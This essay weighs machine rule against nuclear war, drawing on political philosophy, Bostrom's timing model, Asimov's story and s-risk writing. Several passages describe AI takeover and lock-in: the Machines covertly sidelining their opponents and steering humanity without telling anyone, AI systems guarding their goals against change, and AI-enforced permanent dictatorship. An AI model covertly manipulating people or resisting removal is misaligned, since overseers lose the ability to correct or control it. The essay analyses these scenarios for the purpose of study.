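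In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, Immanuel Kant called paternal government the greatest despotism imaginable, even when the ruler is kind. Such a government, he wrote, treats its subjects as children who cannot tell what is good for them and must wait for the ruler to decide how they should be happy. The ruler might be right about what would make them happy, but Kant thought each person was entitled to seek happiness in their own way, provided they left others the same freedom. A machine could violate that entitlement as thoroughly as a king, though with more justification, since it might really know best. Kant's objection would largely not apply to a machine that kept the peace and otherwise let people live as they liked.

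Kant gives even less support to choosing war. In the same essay he denied that subjects had any right to rebel, even against a tyrant, and left them only the freedom to criticise in print. His claim in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that human life on earth no longer has any value if justice perishes is more promising, but he was discussing punishment. His example was a court that spares a condemned criminal who agrees to undergo dangerous medical experiments. He did not suggest that anyone should end human life when justice fails.

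John Stuart Mill came closest to imagining rule by a machine. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he examined the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Mill thought no human could see and manage everything, as such a despot would have to, but he supposed it for the sake of argument. The result would be one man of "superhuman mental activity" running the affairs of a passive people. Mill asked what sort of human beings could develop under such rule, since people who never decide anything important have little reason to learn or care about public affairs. In an advanced country, he considered a good despotism worse than a bad one because it leaves people more passive, and he gave the example of Augustus, whose rule he said prepared the Romans for Tiberius.

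This argument applies whether or not the despot is a person, because the harm is to the character of the ruled. A machine that could manage everything might do more of this harm than any emperor. It might try to prevent the harm by leaving schools and town councils in human hands, though Mill would probably answer that people lose interest in councils that exist only by permission. Still, people have to be alive to develop their abilities, so killing them would not remedy the harm. Mill also accepted despotism over peoples he called barbarians, as long as it improved them. Machines as far above humans as he thought Europeans were above everyone else could claim the same exemption.

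How much would someone have to value self-rule to prefer the war? Let *s* be the share of a good future's value that comes from self-rule, and suppose a kind machine ruler provides everything else in full. Kind machine rule is then worth 1 − *s*. If a nuclear war leaves a fraction *g* of self-rule and a fraction *h* of everything else, the war is better only when

*sg* > (1 − *s*)(1 − *h*).

If the war left self-rule intact but destroyed four-fifths of everything else of value, a person would have to believe that self-rule makes up more than about 44% of the future's value to prefer the war to machine rule. If the war also destroyed half of people's self-rule, the figure would rise to about 62%. If Russell was right that ordered liberty could not survive such a war, close to no self-rule would remain, and almost no percentage would be high enough.

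People who say "at any price" would object to weighing freedom against comfort in this way, but they still have to care what the war does to freedom. Extinction would end self-rule just as machine rule would, so someone who thinks only that self-rule is supremely good has no reason to prefer extinction. To prefer it, they have to believe that being ruled is an evil in itself, so bad that it outweighs everything good in the lives of the ruled. Jaspers's phrase, on its stronger reading, suggests a belief like this. Pettit, Kant and Mill give reasons to hate being ruled, but none of those reasons shows that it is that bad.

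### Having a master and ceasing to matter

All of these writers pictured a ruler, but people might also lose control without one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI systems never seize power or coordinate against anyone, and humans stop being needed.

The argument begins with how ordinary people influence large systems now. Some of that influence is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company, but much more of it exists because economies and states depend on human work. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because they do something useful. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70%. Even the cruellest governments of the past relied on people and tended to collapse if they failed to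 meet basic needs.

If AI systems do most of the work, this dependence ends. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has little reason to represent its citizens. Companies that insist on human decisions lose to those that don't, and the winners use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while their influence shrinks towards nothing, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. They consider even the relative form an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chooses. They also think the loss would be effectively irreversible and could end in extinction.

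This helps show how much self-rule most people have to lose. The farmer with no say over the missiles still has some power over the government, because it needs farmers.

Pettit's account fits this future badly, because many AI systems might own things, trade and make decisions without any one of them being humanity's master. Kant's complaint doesn't fit very well either, since nobody is deciding how people should be happy. Mill's fits almost exactly, because he was worried about what happens to people when nothing important depends on them. People can defy a master, but in a gradual decline there may be no ultimatum to reject, and by the time most people noticed the loss it might be too late to reverse.

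*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is sceptical of such scenarios. It examines the versions by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and points out that both assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while humans lose power. That assumption looks vulnerable. Advanced chips depend on long supply chains and stable governments, so if AI weakened the economy and the state badly enough, it could cut off its own supply of hardware. People might then regain some of their influence, but only through a collapse. This objection is weaker against the comfortable version, in which the economy keeps growing.

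### A rule that ended and a rule that might not

Communist rule in Europe did end, as Russell had said a tyranny could. A Pole who was twenty when the Second World War ended was sixty-four in 1989, when Poland held partly free elections and got a non-Communist prime minister. For that person, "better red than dead" turned out to be good advice. Hook was also right that the choice between war and surrender was false, since the West did neither.

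Hook's worst case was never tested, however. The Soviet Union never ruled the world or had a monopoly of nuclear weapons, and people in Warsaw and Prague could see that life was freer and richer a few hundred miles to the west. Hook's reasons for doubting that anyone could overthrow a worldwide Communist government apply more strongly to machines. Machine rule might leave no free country, and AI systems could watch a resistance movement more closely than any secret police. In the film, Colossus makes almost the same threat that Hook described.

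Russell's hope that later rulers would be better also loses most of its support. Kublai could be better than Genghis because Genghis died, but machines need no heirs. If the machines did change, people would have no part in deciding how. Jaspers's hope that people might eventually recover their freedom applies only if machine rule is reversible. People choosing beforehand couldn't be sure whether it would be, so Russell's argument still carries some weight, depending on how likely it is that the machines could one day be removed.

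Permanence makes machine rule much worse for humanity as a whole, but it is less clear that it makes each life worse. Consider a Pole who died in 1980. He lived his whole adult life under Communist rule and never saw the end of it. If his life was worth living, a similar life under a kinder ruler would seem to be worth living too, whether or not the rule ended after his death. The obvious difference is that he could hope for his grandchildren. Russell thought that hope mattered a great deal, so by his own standard its loss would be serious. (Whether a future can be so miserable that extinction would be better is a separate matter, which concerns suffering more than freedom.)

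### Dying for freedom and killing for it

Christianity Today called the lesser-evil argument a "flight from martyrdom" and "an all-time low for moral expediency". Many people find that criticism compelling. They admire those who died rather than submit, and would think less of someone who would accept anything to stay alive.

But martyrs give up their own lives. A nuclear war would also kill people who would rather have lived under the machines. About three in ten people alive today are under eighteen, and the youngest of them could not be asked which they prefer. If, for illustration, 30% of people would rather die than live under machine rule, then in a war that killed half of humanity at random, about 2.8 billion of the 4 billion dead would not have thought self-rule worth dying for. *On Absolute Morality*, a piece from the Cold War journal *Worldview*, pointed out that anyone who chose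 death over giving in might be choosing it for all of humanity.

Russell made the objection on behalf of neutral countries. A nation may have a right to defend its form of government, he wrote in 1961, but it has no right to exterminate millions of people in countries that want to keep out of the quarrel. He asked how dislike of Communism could entitle anyone to kill people in India and Africa, and whether democracy did not require their consent. The objection is especially awkward for defenders of self-rule, because a government that started a nuclear war to save humanity from machine rule would be deciding the most important question in billions of people's lives without consulting them, which is what it accuses the machines of wanting to do.

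They can reply that surrender is also a choice made for other people. Children and everyone born later would live under machines they never agreed to. Governments went to war against Hitler without the agreement of every child and pacifist, and most people think they were right to. Requiring unanimous consent would rule out both options, because it is impossible to get.

The reply shows that consent alone can't settle the matter, but dissenters would still have different options under the two choices. Under machine rule, a person who would rather die than submit could refuse to obey and accept the consequences, unless the machines found a way to prevent that, whereas a person killed in the war could no longer choose to submit and live. The war against Hitler also left most of the people it was fought for alive to govern themselves, and it left Switzerland and Sweden largely unharmed.

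The objection is weaker against someone who would only risk war. Every nuclear-armed government already imposes that risk on neutral countries, and Hook thought the risk was worth taking to keep the West free. Russell did not think those governments had the right to impose it.

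## The case for accepting machine rule over nuclear catastrophe

The governments that impose the risk of nuclear war show no sign of giving up their weapons, so some people who want to end that risk look to machines instead. They think humans will sooner or later fight such a war if they stay in charge, and that living under a machine government would be better than dying in a nuclear war.

### Macias's argument

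Arturo Macias made the most direct version of this case in the 2023 essay that called AI an "exit strategy" from nuclear danger. His reasoning runs:

1. Nuclear weapons turn lesser crises into mortal ones. A financial crash or a failed harvest cannot end civilisation by itself, but it can help to start a war, and a war can turn nuclear.
2. Economic and political development makes war less likely, but the peace it brings is fragile.
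3. The hardest conflict of interests is the one between human groups, and nuclear weapons have made it a danger to everyone.
4. An AI more intelligent than people, with no group of its own to favour, could govern better than they do.
5. AI is therefore the way out, and people should develop it quickly.

Macias based the second step on events in his lifetime. He was six in 1983, one of the most dangerous years of the Cold War, when Moscow feared that a NATO exercise was cover for an attack. After 1991 the danger seemed to fade. Wealth came to depend on skill more than on land, which made conquest less profitable, and trade tied the elites of rival countries together. Then Xi Jinping replaced collective leadership in China with his own, Russia invaded Ukraine, and North Korea built up an arsenal. Macias concluded that human institutions make too many mistakes for a world with nuclear weapons.

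In the comments, Jackson Wagner proposed better institutions as another way out, such as new voting systems or governments guided partly by prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Macias asked how anyone would export an ideal republic from Switzerland to Russia, China and North Korea, whose rulers would fight to keep their power. Wagner answered that competition had already forced Russia and China to give up central planning, but admitted that an authoritarian leader would resist changing the political system much harder.

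Macias's question is just as difficult for his own proposal. He expected countries that followed an AI's lead to gain a decisive advantage, and he thought its superior judgement would give it great legitimacy. He also called AI a "governance tool" that would propose solutions, but leaders can ignore proposals, as they have ignored good advice about nuclear weapons. Leaders who can overrule the AI can still start a war, so his argument only works if the AI rules, yet much of his essay describes it as an adviser.

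He also thought AI the smaller danger because the galaxy seems empty. He argued that if intelligent species often destroy themselves, nuclear war would explain this emptiness, but an AI that killed its makers would still be around to spread to other stars. Wagner replied that if such an AI spread at close to the speed of light, nobody would see it coming, so the apparent emptiness is not much evidence either way.

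Eight years earlier, Brooks (2015) offered a lighter version of the idea in *Nuclear armaments?*, a New Statesman article. He thought politicians were a bigger threat than AI and suggested that researchers work on "self-driving nations" instead of self-driving cars. Part of his reassurance was that AI wasn't yet very good at anything. That is now out of date, and it never helped his proposal, because an AI too weak to threaten anyone couldn't govern a nation.

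### Asimov's Machines

Macias credited Isaac Asimov with seeing the possibility during the Cold War, in the 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict". It is set in 2052, when four great computers called the Machines run the world economy and have ended famine, unemployment and war. The study guide LitCharts quotes the World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, as saying that once the robots came it mattered less whether the world was "Adam Smith or Karl Marx". Hook and Russell would later argue over which side should give way, but in Asimov's story neither has to, because the Machines have made the dispute between capitalism and communism pointless.

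Byerley is worried because the Machines have begun to make small errors. A steel company produces too much, and a canal project falls two months behind schedule. He notices that the people responsible belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, and he suspects them of disobeying instructions in order to discredit the system. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, thinks the errors are deliberate. The Machines must not let humanity come to harm, and losing the Machines would harm humanity, so in her view they are gently easing their opponents out of important posts. One man who loses his factory gets another job. Calvin also thinks the Machines plan for disobedience, so that a manager who ignores their advice still does what they intended.

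When Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future, Calvin answers that it never had one, because it was always subject to climate, economic forces and the fortunes of war. According to Deseret News (2026), the story ends with Byerley calling the situation horrible, Calvin calling it wonderful, and Asimov leaving the reader to decide. Calvin actually says "Perhaps how wonderful!", which is a little more guarded.

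Her answer is a good one for anyone who thinks self-rule is mostly an illusion. But a drought can't adjust to what people do to protect themselves. Farmers can dig wells and governments can store grain, and over the centuries such measures have given people more control over what happens to them. Nobody in the story can do anything similar about the Machines. Calvin herself suggests that the Machines might decide people would be happier as farmers or herders, with less culture and a smaller population, and would then steer humanity toward that life, preferably without telling anyone.

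The Machines are also kind because Asimov built them that way. Byerley can't check that they are, because the canal would be just as late and the factory owner would lose his factory in the same way if the Machines were removing their opponents simply to keep power. He asks Calvin how they can possibly take a chance on her being right, and she tells him that they must.

### The interests of people now alive

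A simpler argument is that nearly everyone prefers living to dying, even under a government they dislike. Some evidence suggests that people underrate life in circumstances they have not experienced. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf expected them to give up more. Free people who say they would rather be dead than ruled by machines may be making a similar mistake, but the study is only weak evidence for this because losing health is different from losing freedom.

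A kind machine government might also make lives much longer. The notes for *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's earlier book about AI, observed that concern for present people favours faster development, since advanced technology might save them from dying. Bostrom's 2026 paper models this idea mathematically. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day.

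In the simplest version of the model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would bring everyone's risk of death down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed one would kill everyone at once. If the probability of failure is *x*, building it lengthens the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

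Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. With an average of 40 years left, about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. If research reduces the remaining risk by a proportion *r* each year, another year's wait is worthwhile, roughly, while

*rx* > 0.025(1 − *x*).

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, then by this reckoning people could be better off launching a system once its chance of killing them all falls to about 20%, rather than waiting longer. If research is slower, the acceptable risk is higher, because each year of waiting reduces the risk by less.

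Later versions of the model add impatience, aversion to risk and a burst of safety progress once researchers have a finished system to study. In these versions, the best course is usually to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom doesn't present this as a policy, and he warns that a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military projects. He also worries that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could make the future more totalitarian, so people who avoided machine rule would still lose their freedom to other people.

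The risk of nuclear war barely affects these results. Suppose the chance of war is 0.5% a year, as Wagner suggested, and a war would kill half of humanity. That adds 0.25 percentage points to the yearly death rate, a tenth of the risk people already face from all other causes. Someone persuaded by Bostrom would want superintelligence almost as soon in a world without nuclear weapons.

The paper describes success as a superintelligence that cures diseases and gives advice about avoiding war, and it leaves open who governs. Its calculation can still be extended to machine rule. If someone valued a year under machine rule at only a tenth of a free year, the acceptable risk of failure would fall from 97% to about 71%. It would remain that high because success brings a life expectancy of 1,400 years, which can make up for a great deal of lost freedom if life under the machines is worth living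 at all.

If machine rule isn't kind, a long life makes things worse. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that it left out an outcome worse than everyone dying, in which large numbers of people end up in "inescapable servitude". Suppose the only possible results are kind rule and servitude, and people live for 1,400 years under either. If a year of servitude is as bad as an ordinary year is good, a person who cares only about the balance of good and bad years should accept the gamble up to a 49% chance of servitude. If a year of servitude is ten times as bad, the limit is about 9%.

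Other readers objected to ignoring future generations. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that existing people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a more complex view and would not endorse that part as the whole truth. He added that AI might explain the world to people better than anyone does now. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that ignoring future generations was too extreme an assumption to be worth exploring. He wrote that an earlier generation that reasoned this way would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

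The most useful objection came from a commenter who rebuilt the model behind *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, changing only how much people care about later generations. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, someone who cares only about present people would do best to delay superintelligence by eight months. People willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make the future safer for later generations would wait eleven years, and could still expect to live about a thousand years each. Most parents would probably accept that trade. The case for hurrying therefore depends on caring almost nothing about people who come later.

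The same commenter noticed that the simple model rates a 97% risk of killing everyone the same as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy goes up, which doesn't make a risk acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology go ahead. Both answers are reasonable. But if a longer average life can't by itself justify a 97% risk, it can't by itself justify machine rule either, so the case for machine rule has to rest partly on something else.

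### Staying alive to choose again

One possible reason to accept machine rule is that it keeps options open, whereas people who die in a nuclear war can't change their minds. People living under machines might bargain with them, persuade them or wait for them to change, and might still revolt if the machines turned out to be cruel. Nobody knows beforehand what machine rule would be like, which is some reason to prefer the choice that lets people find out and respond.

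The case for accepting machine rule depends heavily on whether people could overthrow a cruel ruler. Suppose, for illustration, that a free and peaceful future has a value of 1, a nuclear catastrophe 0.3, a kind machine ruler 0.8 and a cruel one −1, and that kind and cruel rulers are equally likely. If people could overthrow a cruel ruler in a ruinous revolt that left them with 0.2, machine rule would have an average value of 0.5, which is better than the catastrophe. If they could not, its average value would be −0.1, which is worse. With these invented values, people should accept machine rule only if the chance that they could not overthrow a cruel ruler is below one in three.

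Lock-in defeats bargaining, waiting and persuasion. Bargaining requires having something the machines need, and machines that do all the work and control all the weapons may need nothing from people. Waiting helps only if the machines' power might weaken. A kind ruler might still listen to complaints about housing or schools, but persuasion would not get people a different ruler. Life under such a ruler might be good, but it would have to be good enough to accept with no prospect of reversing the decision.

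People can also lose their options while they wait to see how things turn out. A revolt would be easiest at the start, when people would know least about the machines, because the machines would not yet have taken over the power stations and the police. By the time the machines had shown what they were like, it might be impossible to stop them.

The argument that machine rule leaves more options than nuclear war is more or less persuasive depending on whether one is thinking about the species or the people in it. If enough people survived a war, humanity as a whole would have more choices left than under a permanent machine government. But the people killed in the war would have had more choices under machine rule.

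### Whether the ruler would be kind, and to whom

Defenders of machine rule can argue that a machine ruler that started out kind might well stay kind, even if nobody could remove it. It would lack one reason human rulers behave well, which is that other people can remove them, but it would also lack much of what corrupts people. It would have no children to enrich and no old age to fear. If its goals were good, it would also have a reason to protect them from change, since a future version with worse goals would do less good.

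An unkind machine would have the same reason to protect its goals. People would therefore have to tell a kind machine from an unkind one before handing over power, and tests may not be good enough. In one version of his model, Bostrom assumes that safety tests can usually separate a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% one. Such tests might be adequate for a product that its makers can withdraw, but they give poor assurance when appointing a permanent government.

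Macias expected an AI to be impartial because it isn't human. An AI isn't born into a country, but its developers decide what to reward in training, and they have countries, employers and interests of their own. The commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* who raised the danger of servitude was worried that powerful people would make AI obey them and then use it to dominate everyone else permanently. People would still be ruling, through machines they controlled, but a project meant to produce an impartial machine government could easily end that way.

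Another reader replied that there is no economic motive for servitude once machines do everything better than servants, and that rich people who are selfish but not sadistic would help the poor if it cost them almost nothing. The first commenter thought this missed the point, because powerful people like to feel dominant. A third, asked to trust in the kindness of the powerful, wrote, "How's veganism doing?" People do treat weaker creatures badly when it suits them, but mostly for food, which machines would not need.

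Even without cruelty, the benefits might not reach many people. One commenter imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got to live for 1,400 years. That would raise average life expectancy across eight billion people by about four and a half hours.

Macias's own argument in his exchange with Wagner counts against the idea of an impartial AI. He argued that the Western democracies of 2023 should develop the technology soon because they were the best version of humanity to do it. If a militarised society built it after a nuclear war, he expected the result to be Skynet, the machine in the *Terminator* films. But if AI inherently had no partial interests, it would not matter who built it. Macias could plausibly reply that liberal societies are more likely to build an impartial machine, but impartiality would then depend on the makers and their methods. Two blocs racing for a decisive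 advantage would have little reason to make their machines impartial.

### A decade of nuclear risk as the price

If only some kinds of machine rule are tolerable, the danger of nuclear war is a reason to seek those kinds rather than build whatever comes first. Macias ended his essay by saying that people already on the brink of destruction should "recklessly gamble for resurrection". Wagner preferred to accept another decade of nuclear risk and improve the odds before gambling. Wagner proposed pausing for a few years while Western governments worked out how to restrain the race between companies, then spending about ten years on alignment research in the style of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Wagner opposed an indefinite pause on the grounds that a nuclear war or a developer who ignored the rules would eventually end it badly.

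A similar exchange took place three years later under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where a commenter linked to Macias's essay and was delighted that the idea had become mainstream. The replier distinguished state risk, which grows with the time spent in a condition, from step risk, which people face once, when moving from one condition to another. Building superintelligence to escape nuclear danger makes sense only if the step is less risky than several more decades in the present state, and the replier doubted that it is. Elsewhere in the thread, Bostrom said that a big nuclear war would be devastating for existing people even if humanity later recovered, and that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, concern for those now alive would favour a much slower pace.

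Whether a ten-year delay is worthwhile depends on which deaths one counts. At Wagner's rate, and if a war would kill half of humanity, nuclear war would kill about 200 million people on average during the delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million more would die of other causes. Someone who thinks superintelligence would have saved all of them would count both groups. Research during the delay would then have to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by about ten percentage points to save as many people alive today as the delay would kill. The required reduction falls to about two and a half points for someone who expects no cure for ageing and disease and so counts only the war deaths.

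Someone who shares Wagner's view of the danger from AI could reasonably hope that a decade of serious research would reduce it by ten percentage points. That would be impossible if, as others may believe, the whole danger were only 5%. But this count includes only deaths, so it omits the benefit of making a permanent and cruel machine government less likely. Anyone who fears that outcome more than extinction has a further reason to wait.

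## When a future is worse than extinction

A person who fears a cruel and permanent machine government more than extinction must think that some futures are worse than no future. That judgment requires a zero point, which for a single life is the level at which living is neither better nor worse for someone than not living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a person in terrible, unending agony, whose life is worse for them than no life.

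A history is harder to place because it contains many lives. The simplest method is to add them up, counting good lives as positive and bad lives as negative, with zero where they cancel. By this method, a future with millions of wretched people can still be far above zero if billions of others do well. Some people reject this method because they think no number of happy people makes up for one person in permanent agony. They would put many more futures below zero, possibly including the one humanity would have had anyway. The philosopher David Benatar argues that existence is on balance bad for everyone who exists. If he is right, extinction is better than any future, so his view gives no special reason to fear machines.

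A future can fall far short of what was possible and still be better than extinction, however its value is added up. If a free humanity could have had a future worth 100 and machine rule leaves it one worth 2, that is an existential catastrophe. But extinction would be worth 0, so ending the human race to avoid machine rule would be a mistake.

### Where three theories put zero

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three kinds. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, so zero is where the two balance. On this view, losing control matters only if it affects how people feel. Humiliation or boredom might make some people miserable, but a kind and capable ruler could presumably relieve that. It could even put everyone into Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives users whatever experiences they would most like while they believe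 everything is real. A hedonist would have to call those excellent lives. Nozick thought plugging in would be a serious mistake, and many people agree, but few of them would say the people inside would be better off dead.

Desire theorists think a person's life goes well when they get what they want, so a life falls below zero roughly when frustrated desires outweigh satisfied ones. Loss of control can do much more damage on this view, because most people want to run their own lives, and some versions of the theory give extra weight to desires about the shape of a whole life. If someone wanted freedom more than everything else put together, losing it could put their life below zero even if they lived in luxury.

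That person's great-grandchildren might lose nothing under machine rule, according to this theory, if they had no wish to govern themselves. They might resemble an orphan described in the encyclopedia, who grows up in a monastery, knows nothing of life outside it, and chooses to stay when someone offers him work as a cook or a gardener. Many people take this implication as a reason to doubt the theory. Derek Parfit gave another reason. He imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but makes the user want it badly every morning, with a free supply always at hand. If satisfied desires simply add up, addiction improves the user's life. Machines that could shape what people want might raise everyone's well-being, as the theory measures it, in the same way.

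The third kind of theory lists things, such as friendship and knowledge, that are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The list can include autonomy, meaning living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. Machine rule would take away some autonomy, though perhaps less than it seems, because a person with no say over the government could still choose a career, a spouse and a religion.

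Losing a good on the list lowers a life's total value, but can't by itself make it negative. Someone who never learns any science lacks a good thing, but nobody thinks this makes their life worse than nothing. For life under machine rule to be worse than nothing, being ruled would have to be a grave evil in itself. List theories offer little guidance on how grave, because philosophers have written much less about what is bad for people than about what is good for them.

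A defender of self-rule may object to the adding here too. The encyclopedia describes a soul waiting to be born that can choose either eighty years of fulfilling human life or life as an oyster, with very faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. Many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. John Stuart Mill similarly thought that some pleasures are worth more than any amount of others, and someone could say the same about freedom and comfort. But preferring the human life doesn't mean thinking the oyster would be better off not existing. Even if no amount of comfort is worth as much as freedom, comfort without freedom can still be better than death.

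### Caplan on lasting totalitarianism

The argument that some futures are worse than extinction has to rest on something worse than losing control. One candidate is lasting totalitarianism, which the economist Bryan Caplan discussed in a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. In extracts on Econlib (2005), he wrote that the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones did not last long. Killing inside the Soviet Union fell greatly after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asked whether these regimes were bound to be brief or whether the world was lucky.

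Caplan thought a totalitarian state's survival depended mainly on succession. Such a state lasts if its next leaders believe in it as fiercely as its founders did. But as long as freer countries exist, the state must either let its future leaders learn from them, which weakens their belief, or fall behind. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind. He therefore saw two dangers, technology that solves the problem of succession and political movement towards a single world state.

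*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, applies this to AI. A dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army and police, and engineers could use error correction to keep its goals the same long after the dictator died. The profile calls the result "a fate as bad (or even worse) than extinction" because huge numbers of people would suffer with almost no prospect of escape.

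Showing that a future is worse than extinction takes a different argument from showing that it is as bad. An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile linked Caplan's worry to what the philosopher Toby Ord calls an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia", in which future generations lose the possibility of a good future. That loss explains why permanent tyranny could be about as bad as extinction. To be worse, the tyranny would also have to make most of its subjects' lives not worth living in every generation.

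The worst regimes of the twentieth century might have met that condition for the people in their camps, though whether they met it for most of the population is less clear. The most murderous of them could not have kept killing at the same rate indefinitely. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years. At that rate, ignoring births, fewer than one person in a thousand would be alive after a century. A regime that lasts for thousands of years has to kill more slowly, although it could make people just as miserable.

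Caplan's account of totalitarian cruelty gives some reason to expect less of it from machines. In the opening of *The totalitarian threat*, the finished chapter, he put the dead at over 100 million civilians. He argued that governments needed only a small fraction of the brutality to stay in power, and that most of it served to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. Machines that did all the work would not need willing servants. They might still be cruel if a human dictator had set their goals, which is the case 80,000 Hours describes.

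Caplan himself doesn't support choosing nuclear war. On Econlib in 2008, he gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. He thought such a government would be very bad and warned that exaggerated fears of doom could help create one. But he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect, and he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause.

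### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Some researchers worry about futures far worse than Caplan's. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of events that cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts" relative to expected future suffering. It criticizes the usual idea of existential risk for grouping such events with mere extinction.

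An s-risk need not bring a future below zero. The essay's own example is a future with 10^35 happy individuals in which some event creates 10^25 unhappy ones. That is an enormous amount of misery, but there are ten billion happy individuals for each unhappy one. Whether the whole is better than nothing depends on what the essay calls a normative exchange rate, which is how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. With happiness *H*, suffering *S* and exchange rate *e*, the future is above zero when

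*H* > *eS*.

If the happy and the unhappy feel things equally strongly, someone would need an exchange rate above ten billion to put the example below zero. A future with twice as much happiness as suffering falls below zero for anyone whose rate is above 2, and such rates are much more common. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it is worse than extinction.

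Machines could cause suffering on this scale as a side effect of pursuing other goals. An AI system pursuing some goal across many galaxies might build worker robots or run detailed simulations of the ancient Earth for research, and some of these might contain minds that suffer. A system indifferent to that suffering would accept it for even a slight gain. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to evolution, which filled the world with suffering animals as a by-product. Suffering could also be deliberate, since one side in a conflict might threaten to create it to extort something from a side that cares. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls suffering that comes as a side effect "incidental" and suffering that someone intends "agential".

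The victims in many of these scenarios are not human. A kind machine ruler could give eight billion people good lives while its factories elsewhere were full of suffering minds, and anyone who thinks those minds matter would have to include their suffering when judging its rule. Human extinction might not prevent such suffering either. If an indifferent AI killed everyone and then settled the galaxy, the suffering would come after the last human death. Someone mainly worried about s-risks would compare each outcome with a universe in which nobody is building anything, and a nuclear war that ended technology would come closer to that than an AI that ended humanity.

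Even so, the argument only weakly supports choosing war. If survivors rebuild, they face the same risks again, and the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that rebuilding might lead to worse values and fiercer arms races than today's. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers extinction, vast suffering and the absence of good lives together partly because measures against one can make another more likely.

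There is also no good evidence that simulated minds would suffer, or that machines would create more suffering minds than happy ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that happy minds could also arise by accident, and that the future probably contains more happiness than suffering on average, if the two count equally. But it adds that most of this happiness comes from a few unlikely and wonderful scenarios, so a typical future may be worse than the average one.

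### Good lives without power

But people under machine rule might live well. Most people in history had no power, and some of them were comfortable. According to 80,000 Hours, V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classes every country before 1849 as autocratic, and about half of all countries today. If having no real say in government made a life worse than never existing, that would be true of nearly all lives before the mid-nineteenth century, and almost nobody believes it about their own ancestors.

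The comparison isn't perfect. A king in 1750 could tax a village but couldn't watch it, and the villagers settled many matters among themselves. Machines might supervise people's lives far more closely. But close supervision is bad mainly when the supervisor uses it to stop people doing things they care about, and a kind ruler mostly wouldn't do that. The villagers could also hope that things would change, and lock-in would end that hope. Its loss would hurt people who remembered freedom more than those who didn't.

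Comfortable people might also feel that their lives had no point once machines did everything important. The theories of wellbeing would treat this serious complaint differently. Still, many retired people have no power over anything beyond their own homes and are glad to be alive, so anyone who claims that a kind machine ruler would make life worse than death has to show why. The claim is much easier to defend for a hostile ruler, since permanent torture falls below zero on any of the three theories.

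### One choice worked through

An example with invented numbers makes the stakes easier to see. Suppose we measure wellbeing on a scale where 0 is a life no better than none and 1 is a good life in a free and peaceful world. Suppose also that both outcomes are certain. In one, machines rule 8 billion people, each with wellbeing *w*. In the other, a nuclear war kills 5 billion people and leaves 3 billion. Each survivor's wellbeing is 0.4, because they are poor and often hungry.

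Start with the people alive now, and treat each of them as having a whole life ahead. Machine rule is worth 8*w*, in billions of good lives. The war is worth 3 × 0.4, or 1.2, because the dead get nothing more (this leaves out the pain of dying and the grief). Machine rule is better when

8*w* > 1.2,

which means when *w* is above 0.15. Life under the machines could be quite bad and still be the better choice.

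If *w* is between 0 and 0.15, machine rule is worse than the war but better than extinction. A person can therefore prefer the war without believing that life under machines is worse than death. Machine rule can also be worse than extinction but better than the war. If the survivors' lives were miserable enough to be valued at −0.2, the war would be worth −0.6, and machine rule would be the better choice as long as *w* was above −0.075.

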